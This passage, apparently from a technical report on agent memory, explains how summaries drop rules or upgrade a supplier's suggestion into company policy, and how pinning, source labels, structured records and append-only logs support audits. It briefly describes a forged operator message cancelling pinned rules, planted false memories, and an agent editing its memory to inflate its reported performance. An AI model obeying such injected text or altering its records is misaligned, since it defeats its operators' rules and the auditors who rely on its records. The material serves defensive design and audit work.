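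The kind of rule may also matter. A model may avoid copying someone's program without reading a rule against it, but it cannot guess a spending limit. Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 ProgramBench runs, and in 10 of them it first did so before any compaction, so lost memory did not cause those first violations.

The smaller effect in ordinary work does not mean that developers can ignore the problem. Salle and colleagues saw so few violations that they could easily have missed a real doubling in the number. An accounts assistant also has to apply its approval rule to every payment, which makes it more like Chen's tests than a coding session where half the dropped rules never come up again.

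### How a suggestion becomes a rule

Summaries can also change what they keep. Besides merging separate facts, as in the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, they can make a claim look more official than it was. Suppose the accounts assistant's task in March was long enough for two compactions before it wrote its note:

| Stage | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Email | "We suggest that invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval." | Nothing |
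| First compaction | "The supplier suggests that invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval." | The supplier's name and the date |
| Second compaction | "Approval: none needed from a second person under 500 dollars (supplier's email)." | The word "suggests" |
| Consolidation | "Invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval." | The source |

Each version reasonably shortens the one before, keeping the amount and the basic claim, but what began as a supplier's opinion ends up reading like company policy. The same summaries might also drop the company's real rule, since it is an instruction about how to work.

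Zhan and colleagues call this change "authority collapse" and measured it during consolidation. They wrote pairs of histories that contained the same claim and led to the same later task. In one, the user made the claim, and in the other, it came from a source with no authority to decide the matter. For example, a user might say that her home city is Asterhaven, or a search result might quote a third party saying so. A model might store "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both cases, but an agent is entitled to update the user's profile only in the first.

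The researchers built 350 pairs from 50 customer-service conversations. Seven models wrote memories from them, using seven different prompts, five of which the researchers had adapted from memory products such as Mem0 and LangMem. GPT-5.6 Luna then sorted the results for the unauthorised histories into three classes:

- Omission: no memory contains the claim.
- Authority preserved: every memory of the claim still shows its limits, for instance that it was a suggestion or a third party's report.
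- Authority upgraded: at least one memory presents the claim as the user's own fact, preference or decision, or as a standing rule.

For the histories in which the user had made the claim, the judge recorded only whether a memory retained it.

On average, the models omitted the unauthorised claim in 74.0% of cases, preserved its status in 8.2% and upgraded it in 17.8%. They kept 61.5% of the claims that came from users, so they did favour the right sources. But when they kept an unauthorised claim, they upgraded its status about two times in three.

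The rates varied greatly with the kind of claim. These are five of the seven kinds:

| What the history contained | What it became | Upgraded | Preserved | Omitted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A third party's report | A fact about the user | 39.1% | 15.6% | 45.4% |
| An outside procedure | A standing rule | 34.2% | 5.8% | 60.0% |
| The assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 13.0% | 14.4% | 72.6% |
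| An outside suggestion | The user's preference | 3.3% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| An option reported by a tool | The user's decision | 2.4% | 1.0% | 96.6% |

The supplier's email resembles both an outside procedure and an outside suggestion, which models treated differently. They rarely turned a suggestion into a user's preference, but when they kept an outside procedure at all, they stored it as a standing rule about 86% of the time. A supplier who states a procedure, such as "invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval", may therefore have more lasting influence than one who writes "we suggest".

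The upgraded memories also affected what agents did. The researchers gave seven models a memory with its source removed and a task that depended on it. The agents took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases, compared with 49.4% when the user really had made the claim. The stored sentence was identical, so the agents could not tell the two situations apart.

These percentages come from a stress test in which the researchers inserted invented claims into the conversations, ran each case once, and used the products' instructions outside the products. Errors by the judge are a smaller concern, because adding two more judges and taking a majority vote changed the overall upgrade rate only from 17.8% to 18.0%.

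### Keeping rules out of the summary

If summaries drop rules, the harness can stop summarising the rules. Chen's version, called pinning, copies the rules into a separate buffer, puts them back word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. In the main test, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens to the context. The agents completed 99% of the permitted actions that Chen tested, so pinning did not make them refuse everything.

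Developers can get a similar effect by putting a rule in the system prompt, provided the harness preserves it. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system prompt, but an increase of 50 percentage points when it was a standing instruction from the user. The company's approval policy could go in the system prompt. Yue's request to wait is harder to put there because it came from a user and applied to one job. Pinning could have kept her request, but the harness would also have needed to remove the pin once she approved the deletions.

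Chen's method works only for rules that the harness can quote, so it misses implied constraints. If a model chooses what to pin, it might mistake the supplier's sentence for a company rule, and every later summary would preserve the error. The harness should therefore accept pins only from people entitled to set rules. Even then, violations rose from 0% to 17% when a message in the conversation falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules. Telling the model that nothing in the conversation could override the pins lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes to the rules need a separate channel that text in the conversation can't imitate.

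### Checking the summary against the original

A harness could also compare each summary with the original context before discarding it. Models can do this fairly well when they have a list of rules to look for. In the ProgramBench study, a researcher labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts. Agreement between the researcher and the model on the three rules ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But some models do it poorly. When Chen had three models check for a rule, one marked every summary as having dropped it.

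In an ordinary conversation, nobody has listed the constraints, so another model has to find them first, and it may miss the same ones as the summariser. Saving the full history to a file lets someone check later, but it may not help the agent. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where the file was, task scores did not improve. An agent whose summary omits a rule also has no particular reason to search the file for it.

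A check for missing or incorrect facts would not catch the supplier's false rule, because the email did mention invoices under 500 dollars. The check also has to establish who made the claim and whether anyone at the company accepted it.

### Keeping the source attached

The most direct remedy for altered authority is to tell the summariser to record who said what. Zhan and colleagues first marked the claim and required the models to store it, which raised the upgrade rate to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed, the rate fell to 9.9%. Individual models ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

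Good wording helped less when an agent later had to act on the memory. Naming the source in the sentence only reduced unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 40.5%. A general warning that memories might be unreliable reduced them to 26.2%, but it reduced legitimate actions by nearly as much. It worked better to label each memory as authorised, attested (asserted by the assistant) or unendorsed, and to tell the agent what it could do with each kind. With correct labels, unauthorised actions fell to 5.8%, or 2.7% if the sentence also named the source, and legitimate actions became slightly more common. GPT-5.4 mini was again an exception, taking the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases when it had the label without the source.

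Labels can also be added automatically. In a test of the whole process, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each memory came from, and software turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful legitimate actions went from 139 to 140. The result is strong, but it comes from one combination of models, and the labels could not recover the many useful claims that Gemini had failed to store.

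For the accounts assistant, an "unendorsed" label would allow it to mention the supplier's suggestion but require it to ask before acting on it. The software treats anything in the user's messages as authorised and anything from a tool as unendorsed. This gives the right label when the assistant opens the supplier's email with a tool, but if an employee pastes the email into the conversation, the software could label the supplier's suggestion as the employee's own instruction.

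## Structured memory records

A label such as "unendorsed" gives software something to check without interpreting the sentence beside it. Developers can add more structure of this kind to a pile of notes:

- Types sort entries into kinds, such as "payment rule" or "event", so that the harness can treat each kind differently.
- Fields hold one item of information each, such as the sender of an email.
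- Links connect an entry to related ones, for example a rule to the message it came from.
- Dates record when a fact held and when the agent learned it.
- Rules for change settle what happens to an old entry when a new one contradicts it.

Structure also allows more precise searches. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, notes that a vector index can find the entries most similar to a query but loses the relationships between them, whereas a database can find every failure of a particular service in the past week. However, somebody has to design the schema, the list of types and fields, beforehand. If the schema has a "source" field, an employee could search for every payment rule that came from outside the company. In a file of loose notes, the same search would miss the supplier's rule, because the note no longer mentions a supplier.

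### Four designs

Suppose the supplier's email arrived on 12 March. Four common designs would store it differently:

| Design | What it writes | How it finds an entry | How it revises one | What the email becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files (Claude Code) | Notes in text files | The harness loads an index and the model opens other files | The model or a person edits the text | A line in a notes file |
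| Paged memory (MemGPT) | All messages, plus notes the model chooses to make | Some notes are always in the prompt, and the model searches for the rest | The model rewrites its notes, but the messages stay | The full email in a database, and perhaps a line in the notes |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Short statements | Search by meaning, keywords and names | It now only adds statements, but it used to change and delete them | "Invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval" |
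| Dated graph (Zep) | Facts as links between people, things and ideas | Relevance to the current session | A new fact ends an old one, which stays in the store | A link from "invoices under 500 dollars" to "no second approval", dated 12 March |

Claude Code's memory has very little structure. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) lists four types of note (user, feedback, project and reference), all of which are text and follow the same rules for change. People can easily read and correct such notes, an advantage that *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes to textual memory in general. But unless someone keeps earlier versions of the file, correcting a note erases what it used to say.

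*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) adapts an idea from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT's prompt contains fixed instructions, a small block of notes and a queue of recent messages. When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the harness warns the model to save anything important. When the window is full, the harness replaces about half of the messages with a summary. The replaced messages stay in a database that the model can search.

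MemGPT would therefore keep the supplier's email in full. The block of notes is riskier because if the model writes the approval rule there, the rule appears in every later prompt until the model removes it. Packer and colleagues call this block "working context", but it is a long-term store by the definition used here because it holds lasting facts about the user.

Mem0 originally worked in two steps (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). First, a model read the two latest messages, the ten before them and a summary of the conversation, and extracted candidate facts. Then, for each candidate, the harness fetched the ten most similar memories and the model chose one of four operations: add the fact, update an old memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicted, or change nothing.

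This procedure could have done more damage than storing a false note. If the store already contained the company's real rule, "Every invoice needs a second approval", the model might have classified the supplier's claim as contradicting it and deleted the rule. The model chose an operation by comparing the statements' meanings, and Chhikara and colleagues describe no step that compares the authority of the people who made them.

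Mem0 has since dropped the second step. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, the new version makes one call to a model and only adds facts. Mem0 explains that overwriting had sometimes erased key information and deletion had sometimes removed facts that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store now keeps both facts, and the search should rank the current city higher. An independent code review titled *Mem0*, last updated in May 2026, found the same process in the open-source version. However, Mem0 also offers a plugin that merges duplicates, drops stale entries and rewrites vague ones.

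The company's real rule is safer in the new version, but the supplier's claim is stored alongside it, and the search has to rank the two. Mem0 also used to ignore many of the agent's own statements but now stores them "with equal weight", which could make matters worse. If the assistant tells an employee that a small invoice needs no second approval, that remark could become a memory with the same standing as a manager's instruction.

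Zep builds a graph where each node is an entity, such as a supplier, and each edge is a fact connecting two entities. A program can combine several facts by starting at one node and following the edges. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) gives this as a main advantage of graphs. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes three levels in Zep: the original messages, the entities and facts extracted from them, and summaries of related groups. Each edge has four dates: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system retired it.

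Suppose the finance manager mentions on 20 March that a supplier changed banks on 1 March. The system records that the old account's edge stopped being true on 1 March and that it retired the edge on 20 March. If the assistant paid the old account on 10 March, these dates show that the payment was wrong and that the assistant had not yet received news of the change.

When new information arrives, Zep's software searches the graph for conflicts by meaning, keywords and links, according to Neo4j's *Graphiti*. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* explains that the software marks a superseded fact as invalid instead of deleting it. Keeping the old fact makes mistakes easier to reverse, but the supplier's email could still lead the software to put a false end date on the company's real rule.

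### Accuracy and cost

All three products did well in their makers' tests. In the MemGPT paper, GPT-4 answered 32.1% of questions about earlier conversations correctly on its own and 92.5% with MemGPT. MemGPT had an advantage because it could search the full conversations, while GPT-4 alone had only a summary. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Zep* that Zep beat MemGPT on the same test.

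Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. Mem0 scored 26% higher, in relative terms, than OpenAI's memory feature. Compared with putting the whole conversation into the context window, it used over 90% fewer tokens and had a 91% lower 95th-percentile response time. A version that stored facts as a graph of linked records scored only about 2% higher than the basic one.

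Mem0 now reports 92.5% on LoCoMo, up from 71.4% with its previous method. It uses about 7,000 tokens per question, more than a quarter of the average LoCoMo conversation of about 26,000 tokens. The scores come from Mem0's paid service, and the company warns users of the free version to expect different numbers.

LoCoMo itself is also unreliable. Roynard cites a community audit that found that 6.4% of its reference answers were wrong and that its automated judge accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers. On LongMemEval, another test that Mem0 uses, the history for each question fits into a single context window, so a system can do well without searching its memory. In *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, Ai (2026) criticizes memory benchmarks more broadly for covering narrow tasks and lacking a well-defined evaluation protocol.

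Results from outside these companies support memory in general more than any one design. Du reports that on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on earlier ones, an agent with active memory completed over 80% of tasks, compared with about 45% for one with only a long context. BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to ten million tokens, includes questions about contradictory statements. In the results Roynard cites, every system scored below 0.05 out of 1 on those questions at ten million tokens. Mem0 has since reported an overall BEAM score of 48.6% at the same length, but that doesn't show how well Mem0 handles contradictions.

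### A full record and its correction

A source and a date don't establish whether the speaker was entitled to decide the matter, so the accounts assistant needs a field for that as well. Here is an invented record of the supplier's claim, before and after a manager corrects it on 20 April:

| Field of record 41 | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "Invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval" | Unchanged |
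| Type | Outsider's claim | Unchanged |
| Source | Supplier's email, message 2291 | Unchanged |
| Speaker's authority | None over payment rules | Unchanged |
| Learned | 12 March | Unchanged |
| Valid | Unconfirmed | Never |
| Permitted use | Mention to employees, but don't use to approve payments | Investigations only |
| Derived entries | Record 52, 9 April: "Paid the 480-dollar invoice with one approval, as usual" | Record 52, marked for review |
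| Replaced by | Nothing | Record 63 |

The manager writes, "Every invoice needs a second approval, and always has." The harness then makes the correction in five steps:

1. It checks that the manager is on the company's list of people who may set payment rules.
2. It saves the manager's statement as record 63, with her message as the source.
3. It marks record 41 as never valid and links it to record 63.
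4. It follows the link to record 52. The payment did happen, so the harness keeps the event, but it writes a new version without "as usual", because a later model could learn the false rule again from those words.
5. It leaves record 41 out of ordinary searches from then on.

The word "never" in the validity field matters because an end date of 20 April would imply that the payment on 9 April had followed a valid rule. An end date would be correct if the company had allowed single approvals until 20 April and then changed its policy.

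The correction, like a deletion, applies only to copies the harness can trace, so a summary with no link to record 41 would keep the false rule.

### Separate rules for facts and experiences

Record 41 stays in the store after the correction, whereas many systems gradually give old entries less weight. Roynard argues that the two treatments suit different kinds of memory and that most systems wrongly apply one to everything. His example is NornicDB, a database for agents that gives general facts a half-life of 69 days. After 207 days, such a fact has an eighth of its original weight, even if it is still true.

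Roynard's paper, published in April 2026, proposes four layers:

| Layer | What it holds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts about the world, with their sources | A newer fact supersedes an older one, and the store keeps both |
| Memory | What happened to the agent | Entries fade with time unless later events reinforce them |
| Wisdom | Lessons about how to act | Lessons change only when enough evidence accumulates |
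| Intelligence | Reasoning during the current call | Nothing remains afterwards |

One remark can produce entries in several layers. "The user prefers dark mode" is knowledge, which a new preference would supersede. "The user mentioned dark mode yesterday" is a memory that can fade. "Check the user's theme before answering questions about design" is wisdom. Sumers and colleagues also separate facts from events, but Roynard objects that their scheme gives both the same rules for how they change.

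He would still let a search favour recent facts. This affects only the order of the results, so an old fact remains available when someone needs it, whereas decay changes what the store holds.

For the accounts assistant, the benefit depends on storing the email in the right layer. If the model stored it as an experience ("a supplier suggested this in March"), it would fade. But by default, Roynard's scheme treats checkable statements with a named source as knowledge, which doesn't fade. If the model stored the supplier's sentence as a fact about company policy, it would last until someone noticed the mistake.

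The wisdom layer has a similar weakness. A lesson becomes a "core" pattern once at least three independent sessions support it, and an "anchor", which resists change, after ten rounds of consolidation without contradiction. Roynard wants evidence because models tend to agree with users, so a user's approval alone could promote a bad lesson. But if the supplier put the same sentence in every email, a harness that only counted sessions could treat the repetition as support.

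Roynard built one program to store facts and another to store experiences, then tested them on 80 BEAM questions about contradictions and the timing of events. The separate stores scored 46.3%, while a single store scored 33.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 22 percentage points, so the gain could be small.

That result also relied on perfect sorting, since the test used the benchmark's own category for each question to choose which store to search. In a comparison covering two conversations, the separate stores scored 12.5 points lower than the single one when a simple keyword rule chose the store. The same model wrote and graded the answers, and the test didn't separate the effect of the rules for change from the effect of sending questions to the right store. Roynard calls the work a position paper and claims only that the separation is feasible. He also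 accepts that a single layer for facts and lessons, with a field for how stable each entry is, would be a workable alternative.

### Checks between the agent and its store

Roynard's rules govern how entries change once they are in the store. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose checks on what gets in and out. Their Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework (SSGM), published in March 2026, puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory. It has four parts:

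- A write gate compares each new entry with a protected set of core facts and rejects contradictions.
- A read filter removes entries that are too old or lack a cryptographic signature from a trusted source.
- Access rules restrict which users and agents can retrieve each entry.
- An append-only log keeps the original events, so that software can periodically compare the working memory with them and repair it.

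If M is the current memory and ΔM is the proposed entry, the new memory is M ∪ ΔM when ΔM is consistent with the core facts, and M otherwise. If the core facts include "every invoice needs a second approval", the gate should reject the supplier's rule. If they include nothing about approvals, nothing contradicts the rule and the gate lets it in. The signature may not help either, because the trusted accounts assistant wrote the note.

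The read filter also conflicts with Roynard's proposal, because it applies decay to facts as well as experiences. It gives each entry a relevance score:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, η sets how quickly entries fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. If η is 30 days, κ is 1 and the filter removes anything below 0.2, an entry disappears after about 48 days without use. The assistant would lose a true rule it needs only for the annual accounts, while regular use would preserve the false one, as in ACT-R.

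Lam and colleagues also argue mathematically that the log limits drift, the gradual distortion caused by repeated summarising. If each rewrite adds an error of at most 0.01, 100 rewrites could produce a total error of 1. A repair after every 10 rewrites keeps the error near 0.1, plus any error the repair leaves behind. The argument assumes that repairs work well, which is difficult to achieve. A repair could restore the word "suggests" from the supplier's email, but it couldn't establish whether the suggestion was company policy.

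Lam and colleagues did not test SSGM, which they describe as conceptual. They offer hypotheses for others to test, for example that the gates keep drift within limits over more than 100 turns and that contradiction checks slow writing to memory. They acknowledge that a strict gate could reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. If the company really did exempt small invoices, the gate would block the new rule until somebody changed the core facts.

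### Whether structure makes memory safer

The harness can fill in some fields without a model's help. It can copy the time, the message number and the sender's address, and it can look up the speaker's authority in a list that the company maintains. But a model usually writes the statement and chooses its type, and in tests by Zhan and colleagues, models often turned outside procedures into standing rules. A model that makes this mistake could easily also write "payment rule" in the type field, which would make the record look more official than a loose note. Leaving a field empty is safer than letting the model guess.

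A schema can also be too rigid. Suppose the manager says one supplier's invoices need three approvals until a legal dispute ends. A "valid until" field that accepts only dates can't hold that condition, so the model has to invent a date or leave out the time limit. A free-text field could hold the condition, but the harness couldn't enforce it.

An accurate field has no effect unless a program or model uses it. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for recording dates but ignoring them when it retrieves memories. According to *Key Concepts*, Zep's documentation for an earlier version, the text that the agent receives includes the dates on which facts became valid and invalid. These accounts can both be true, because a search can return an outdated fact with its end date attached, leaving the model to notice the date. In the invented record, the assistant paid the 480-dollar invoice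 even though the permitted-use field prohibited relying on the supplier's claim. GPT-5.4 mini made this kind of mistake in the labelling tests by Zhan and colleagues.

Fields protect more reliably when the harness, rather than the model, acts on them. Mem0 lets developers give a memory an expiry date, after which ordinary searches no longer return it, although anyone with its ID can still fetch it. The accounts harness could enforce the permitted use field in the same way, by withholding record 41 from any task in which the assistant can make payments. During those tasks, the assistant couldn't mistake the supplier's suggestion for a rule, but it also couldn't warn an employee about it.

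## What an audit of memory requires

Suppose that on 16 April the company's auditor notices that the accounts assistant paid a 480-dollar invoice a week earlier with only one approval. She could ask three questions about the assistant's memory:

- Contents: what was in the store when the assistant made the payment?
- Origin: where did each entry come from?
- Cause: did any entry lead the assistant to skip the second approval?

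Reading the store shows her only what it contains on the day she reads it. If the assistant has rewritten its notes since the payment, she sees the new version. If she finds the sentence "Invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval", she can't tell from it who said so. She also can't tell whether the assistant would have skipped the approval without that note, since agents without memory make mistakes too.

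The harness can record only some of the missing evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between links that software logs as they happen, links that someone infers afterwards, and links that the agent reports. The harness can log that the note was in the context window, but the auditor has to infer whether it changed the decision. Asking the assistant gives the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

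Wang and colleagues also distinguish what causes an action from what justifies it. The supplier's note may have caused the assistant to pay, but it did not justify the payment.

### DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, that users should be able to add and delete them, that the memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them.

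Interpretable memories let people find out what an agent did without having watched it. Raw records such as video would often be too large to store and search, so DeChant expects agents to compress their memories. People would then read summaries, perhaps ones that report only dangerous actions, or ask questions such as "what was different this time?" The auditor then depends on the system that writes the summaries and answers, which may leave out details she needs. Memories stored as plain text avoid that problem, but they can still affect a model in ways a reader wouldn't guess. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues added routine notes about software to agents' memories, the agents exposed passwords more often, although a reader would have found nothing wrong with the notes.

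Users need to be able to delete memories to protect their privacy or a trade secret. They may also want to add memories, such as an account of another agent's mistake to serve as a warning, or a standard set that makes several agents behave alike. Deletion is a problem for an auditor because the person who can delete a memory may be the person under investigation. If the employee who requested the 480-dollar payment deletes the note, the assistant stops relying on it, but the auditor loses her evidence. An added episode can also mislead her if it isn't labeled as added, because it looks like something the agent did.

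Memories have to be detachable so that users can remove them completely. In the human brain, by contrast, parts of a single memory are spread over many regions. DeChant accepts that an agent with a cleanly separate memory may be unable to use it in all the ways people use theirs. The usual design, a store outside the model that the harness searches, meets this requirement well. It also lets an auditor rerun a task with one entry missing.

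Removing an entry from an agent's memory doesn't remove what the agent has already built from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly derived new skills from its earlier experience. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

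The ban on editing protects the record from the agent whose actions it describes. DeChant is concerned about an agent that learns from rewards and uses its memory to report how well it did. Such an agent might get more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work. He accepts that a system has to edit a memory while creating it, but wants the agent to leave it intact afterwards.

Agents that maintain their own notes break this rule for good reason. Claude Code and MemGPT both let the model rewrite what it has saved, because facts change and first impressions can be wrong. If a supplier changes its bank account, an assistant that can't revise its note will keep reading the old account number until an employee intervenes. A ban on rewriting saved notes would not have prevented the false approval rule either, because the claim lost its source while the assistant was first writing the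 note, when editing is still allowed. The ban would then have stopped the assistant from correcting its mistake.

### An append-only log with an editable view

Developers can let an agent revise its notes and still keep the earlier versions. The harness adds every event to a log that nobody edits and builds the agent's current notes from it. When the agent deletes a note, the harness adds a deletion event. The agent no longer sees the note, but the events that created it stay in the log.

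| Date | Event in the log | Notes the assistant can see |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Reads the supplier's email, message 2291 | None |
| 12 March | Writes note A: "Invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval" | Note A |
| 9 April | Retrieves note A and pays the 480-dollar invoice | Note A |
| 15 April | Rewrites note A as "Small invoices: single approval, as usual" | The new wording |

On 16 April, the auditor can read the new wording directly. To see what the assistant had in memory on 9 April, she replays the logged events up to the payment. This works only if the log contains the text of each note, because a model asked to summarise the email again might write something different.

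*The Log is the Agent* (2026) treats the log as the primary record, from which every form of memory is computed. It claims complete provenance and exact replay, and calls provenance in ordinary memory products "at best partial". *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations shared by several coding agents. Its log records each event, who produced it and in which workspace, and developers can add summaries or search indexes later as views of the log. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, logs every model call and tool use in a tree under the request that started it, so a person can trace any stored fact to the step that created it.

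This arrangement achieves much of what the ban on editing was for, but the agent can still rewrite notes in its view, which changes the notes used in later tasks. The log only lets people discover these changes, and only if the agent cannot alter the log.

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the harness write the log to a separate store that the agent can't modify. Each record includes a hash of the previous record, a short code computed from that record's contents. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. This does not protect against a company that controls the store and rewrites the whole chain of records. Outsiders sometimes plant false memories, which gives developers another reason to record each memory's source and protect the log.

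### Tracing the payment

With such a log, the auditor could investigate the payment in four steps:

1. She finds the payment and the exact text that the harness gave the model. It contains note A and several other entries.
2. She follows each entry back to its source. Note A leads to the task on 12 March, when the context window held the company's instructions, an invoice and the supplier's email. Only the email contains the claim about small invoices.
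3. She recreates the decision on a test system with a simulated payment tool, so that no money moves. She runs it with note A in the context and then without it.
4. She compares how often the assistant skips the second approval.

Everything except the note has to stay the same. If she deleted the note and let the harness search the store again, the harness might retrieve a different entry instead. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the set of retrieved memories before testing and removing entries only from that set. The auditor also needs the same version of the model, so it helps if the company has followed Microsoft's advice to record the model version with every memory.

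Even identical text may not recreate the decision. Servers that run language models often keep intermediate results from earlier text to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which results left over from an abandoned step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Recomputing the intermediate results fixed every case, so the auditor should have the server do this before each run.

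She can also reword the note instead of removing it. If the assistant asks for a second approval once the note begins "A supplier suggested that", losing the source contributed to the mistake. Lin and colleagues report related evidence from Mao and colleagues' sycophancy benchmark. Stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

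Auditors can't measure the effect of a missing memory by removing entries. According to *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), standard evaluations don't show whether a failure came from missing memory, poor retrieval, irrelevant entries or harmful ones. If the company's real approval rule was missing from the context on 9 April, the auditor has to add it and run the task again.

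### Why one rerun proves little

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can make different decisions from the same input. Suppose the assistant skips the second approval in 70% of runs with note A and 20% of runs without it. If the auditor runs each version once, she has a 56% chance of seeing the assistant skip the approval only with the note, a 38% chance of seeing the same decision both times, and a 6% chance of seeing it skip the approval only without the note.

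A single comparison can also make a harmless note look responsible. If the assistant skipped the approval half the time with or without note A, and each version were run once, there would be a 25% chance that it skipped the approval only in the run with the note.

It is better to compare probabilities. Let p(S) be the probability that the assistant skips the second approval when its context contains the set of memories S. If M is everything the harness retrieved, the effect of removing note A is:

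effect of A = p(M) − p(M without A)

Yang and colleagues likewise score each set of memories by averaging the result over the model's possible answers. If the auditor ran each version 50 times and the agent skipped approval in 35 runs with the note and 10 without it, the estimated effect would be 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33 to 67.

### When entries interact

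Even with many runs, removing one note at a time can miss the cause. Suppose the harness also retrieved note B, which repeats note A's rule about small invoices in other words. If the auditor removes only one of the notes, the assistant follows the other and behaves the same way, so both notes appear harmless.

Notes can also cause harm only in combination. For example, A might read "Trusted suppliers need no second approval" and B "This supplier is trusted". The invented figures below show how often the assistant would skip the approval in each situation:

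| | A and B repeat the same rule | A and B work only together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither note | 20% | 20% |
| Only A | 70% | 20% |
| Only B | 70% | 20% |
| Both notes | 70% | 70% |
| Effect of removing either one | 0 points | 50 points |
| Shapley value of each note | 25 points | 25 points |
| Interaction | −50 points | +50 points |

The two notes together raise the rate by 50 points in both situations. When they repeat each other, removing either one alone leaves the rate unchanged, so this test attributes none of the increase to either note. When they work only together, removing either one eliminates the whole increase, so the test attributes all 50 points to each note and counts the increase twice.

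Yang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A note's Shapley value is how much the rate changes when that note is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the notes one at a time to an empty context. When A and B repeat the same rule, whichever comes first adds 50 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 25.

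Shapley values don't show which of the two situations the auditor faces, so Yang and colleagues also measure how pairs of entries interact. For two notes, A and B, the interaction is the rate with both notes, minus the rate with only A, minus the rate with only B, plus the rate with neither. A negative result means the notes duplicate each other, and a positive one means they reinforce each other.

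These calculations take many runs. Twenty retrieved entries form more than a million possible sets, so Yang and colleagues sample random orders instead of testing every set. For K entries and L sampled orders, the probability that any estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most:

2K × exp(−Lε²/2)

With 20 entries, 335 orders are enough to keep this probability below 5% for an error of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. That could still mean testing more than 5,000 different sets. The bound also doesn't account for random variation in the model's answers, so the auditor would have to run each set several times to estimate its score.

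Yang and colleagues tested their method on ten collections of long dialogues into which they had inserted harmful memories. It found 85.9% of those memories. Hiding the memories it identified restored correct performance in 82.3% of cases, 25.5 percentage points more than testing one removal at a time. These tests had a known correct answer. The auditor has one too, because the company requires a second approval for every invoice, but many decisions can't be checked against such a rule.

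### How much current systems record

*Always-On Agents* classified 435 works by the memory operations they cover. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, but audit appeared in only 88. Rollback, which means undoing the decisions and effects that a bad memory caused, appeared in 27. The collection includes benchmarks and surveys as well as working systems, and the researchers call it a map of the field, not a complete count. The counts indicate where research has concentrated, but they don't measure what share of commercial agents people can audit.

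The survey argues that audit and rollback both fail when a system hasn't recorded provenance. Suppose the auditor finds the false note but has no record of which payments relied on it. She can't explain the earlier payments, and the company can't tell which ones to correct. The company would have to check every invoice under 500 dollars that the assistant has paid since 12 March.

Lin and colleagues add, however, that a company can restore a snapshot of the whole memory without knowing how its entries are related. Restoring the 11 March snapshot would remove the false note but, like any reset, would also lose later corrections, and it would not identify the affected payments.

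Undoing a payment is harder than correcting a stored fact, because the money has left the company. Rolling back the agent can make things worse. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent restored to an earlier point may resend a request in a slightly different form, which an outside service then treats as new. The accounts assistant could pay the same invoice twice this way.

Wang and colleagues treat each memory as a piece of evidence with an origin, a history of changes and a period in which it is valid. They assessed seven memory systems on this basis, including MemGPT, Mem0 and Generative Agents. All seven at least partially supported writing and retrieval, but none fully supported handling conflicts between memories or checking a memory against its evidence. Some security tools that track information flow did better, but they observe memory from outside and show how the current run uses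 an entry, not how that entry developed over earlier sessions.

The same survey listed benchmarks for tracing evidence in 25 entries, and none tested the complete chain. The published descriptions of the tracing systems also reported no protection against later changes to the records. These findings come from a selected set of 71 works, which the researchers assessed without a second independent reviewer.

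### Testing better records

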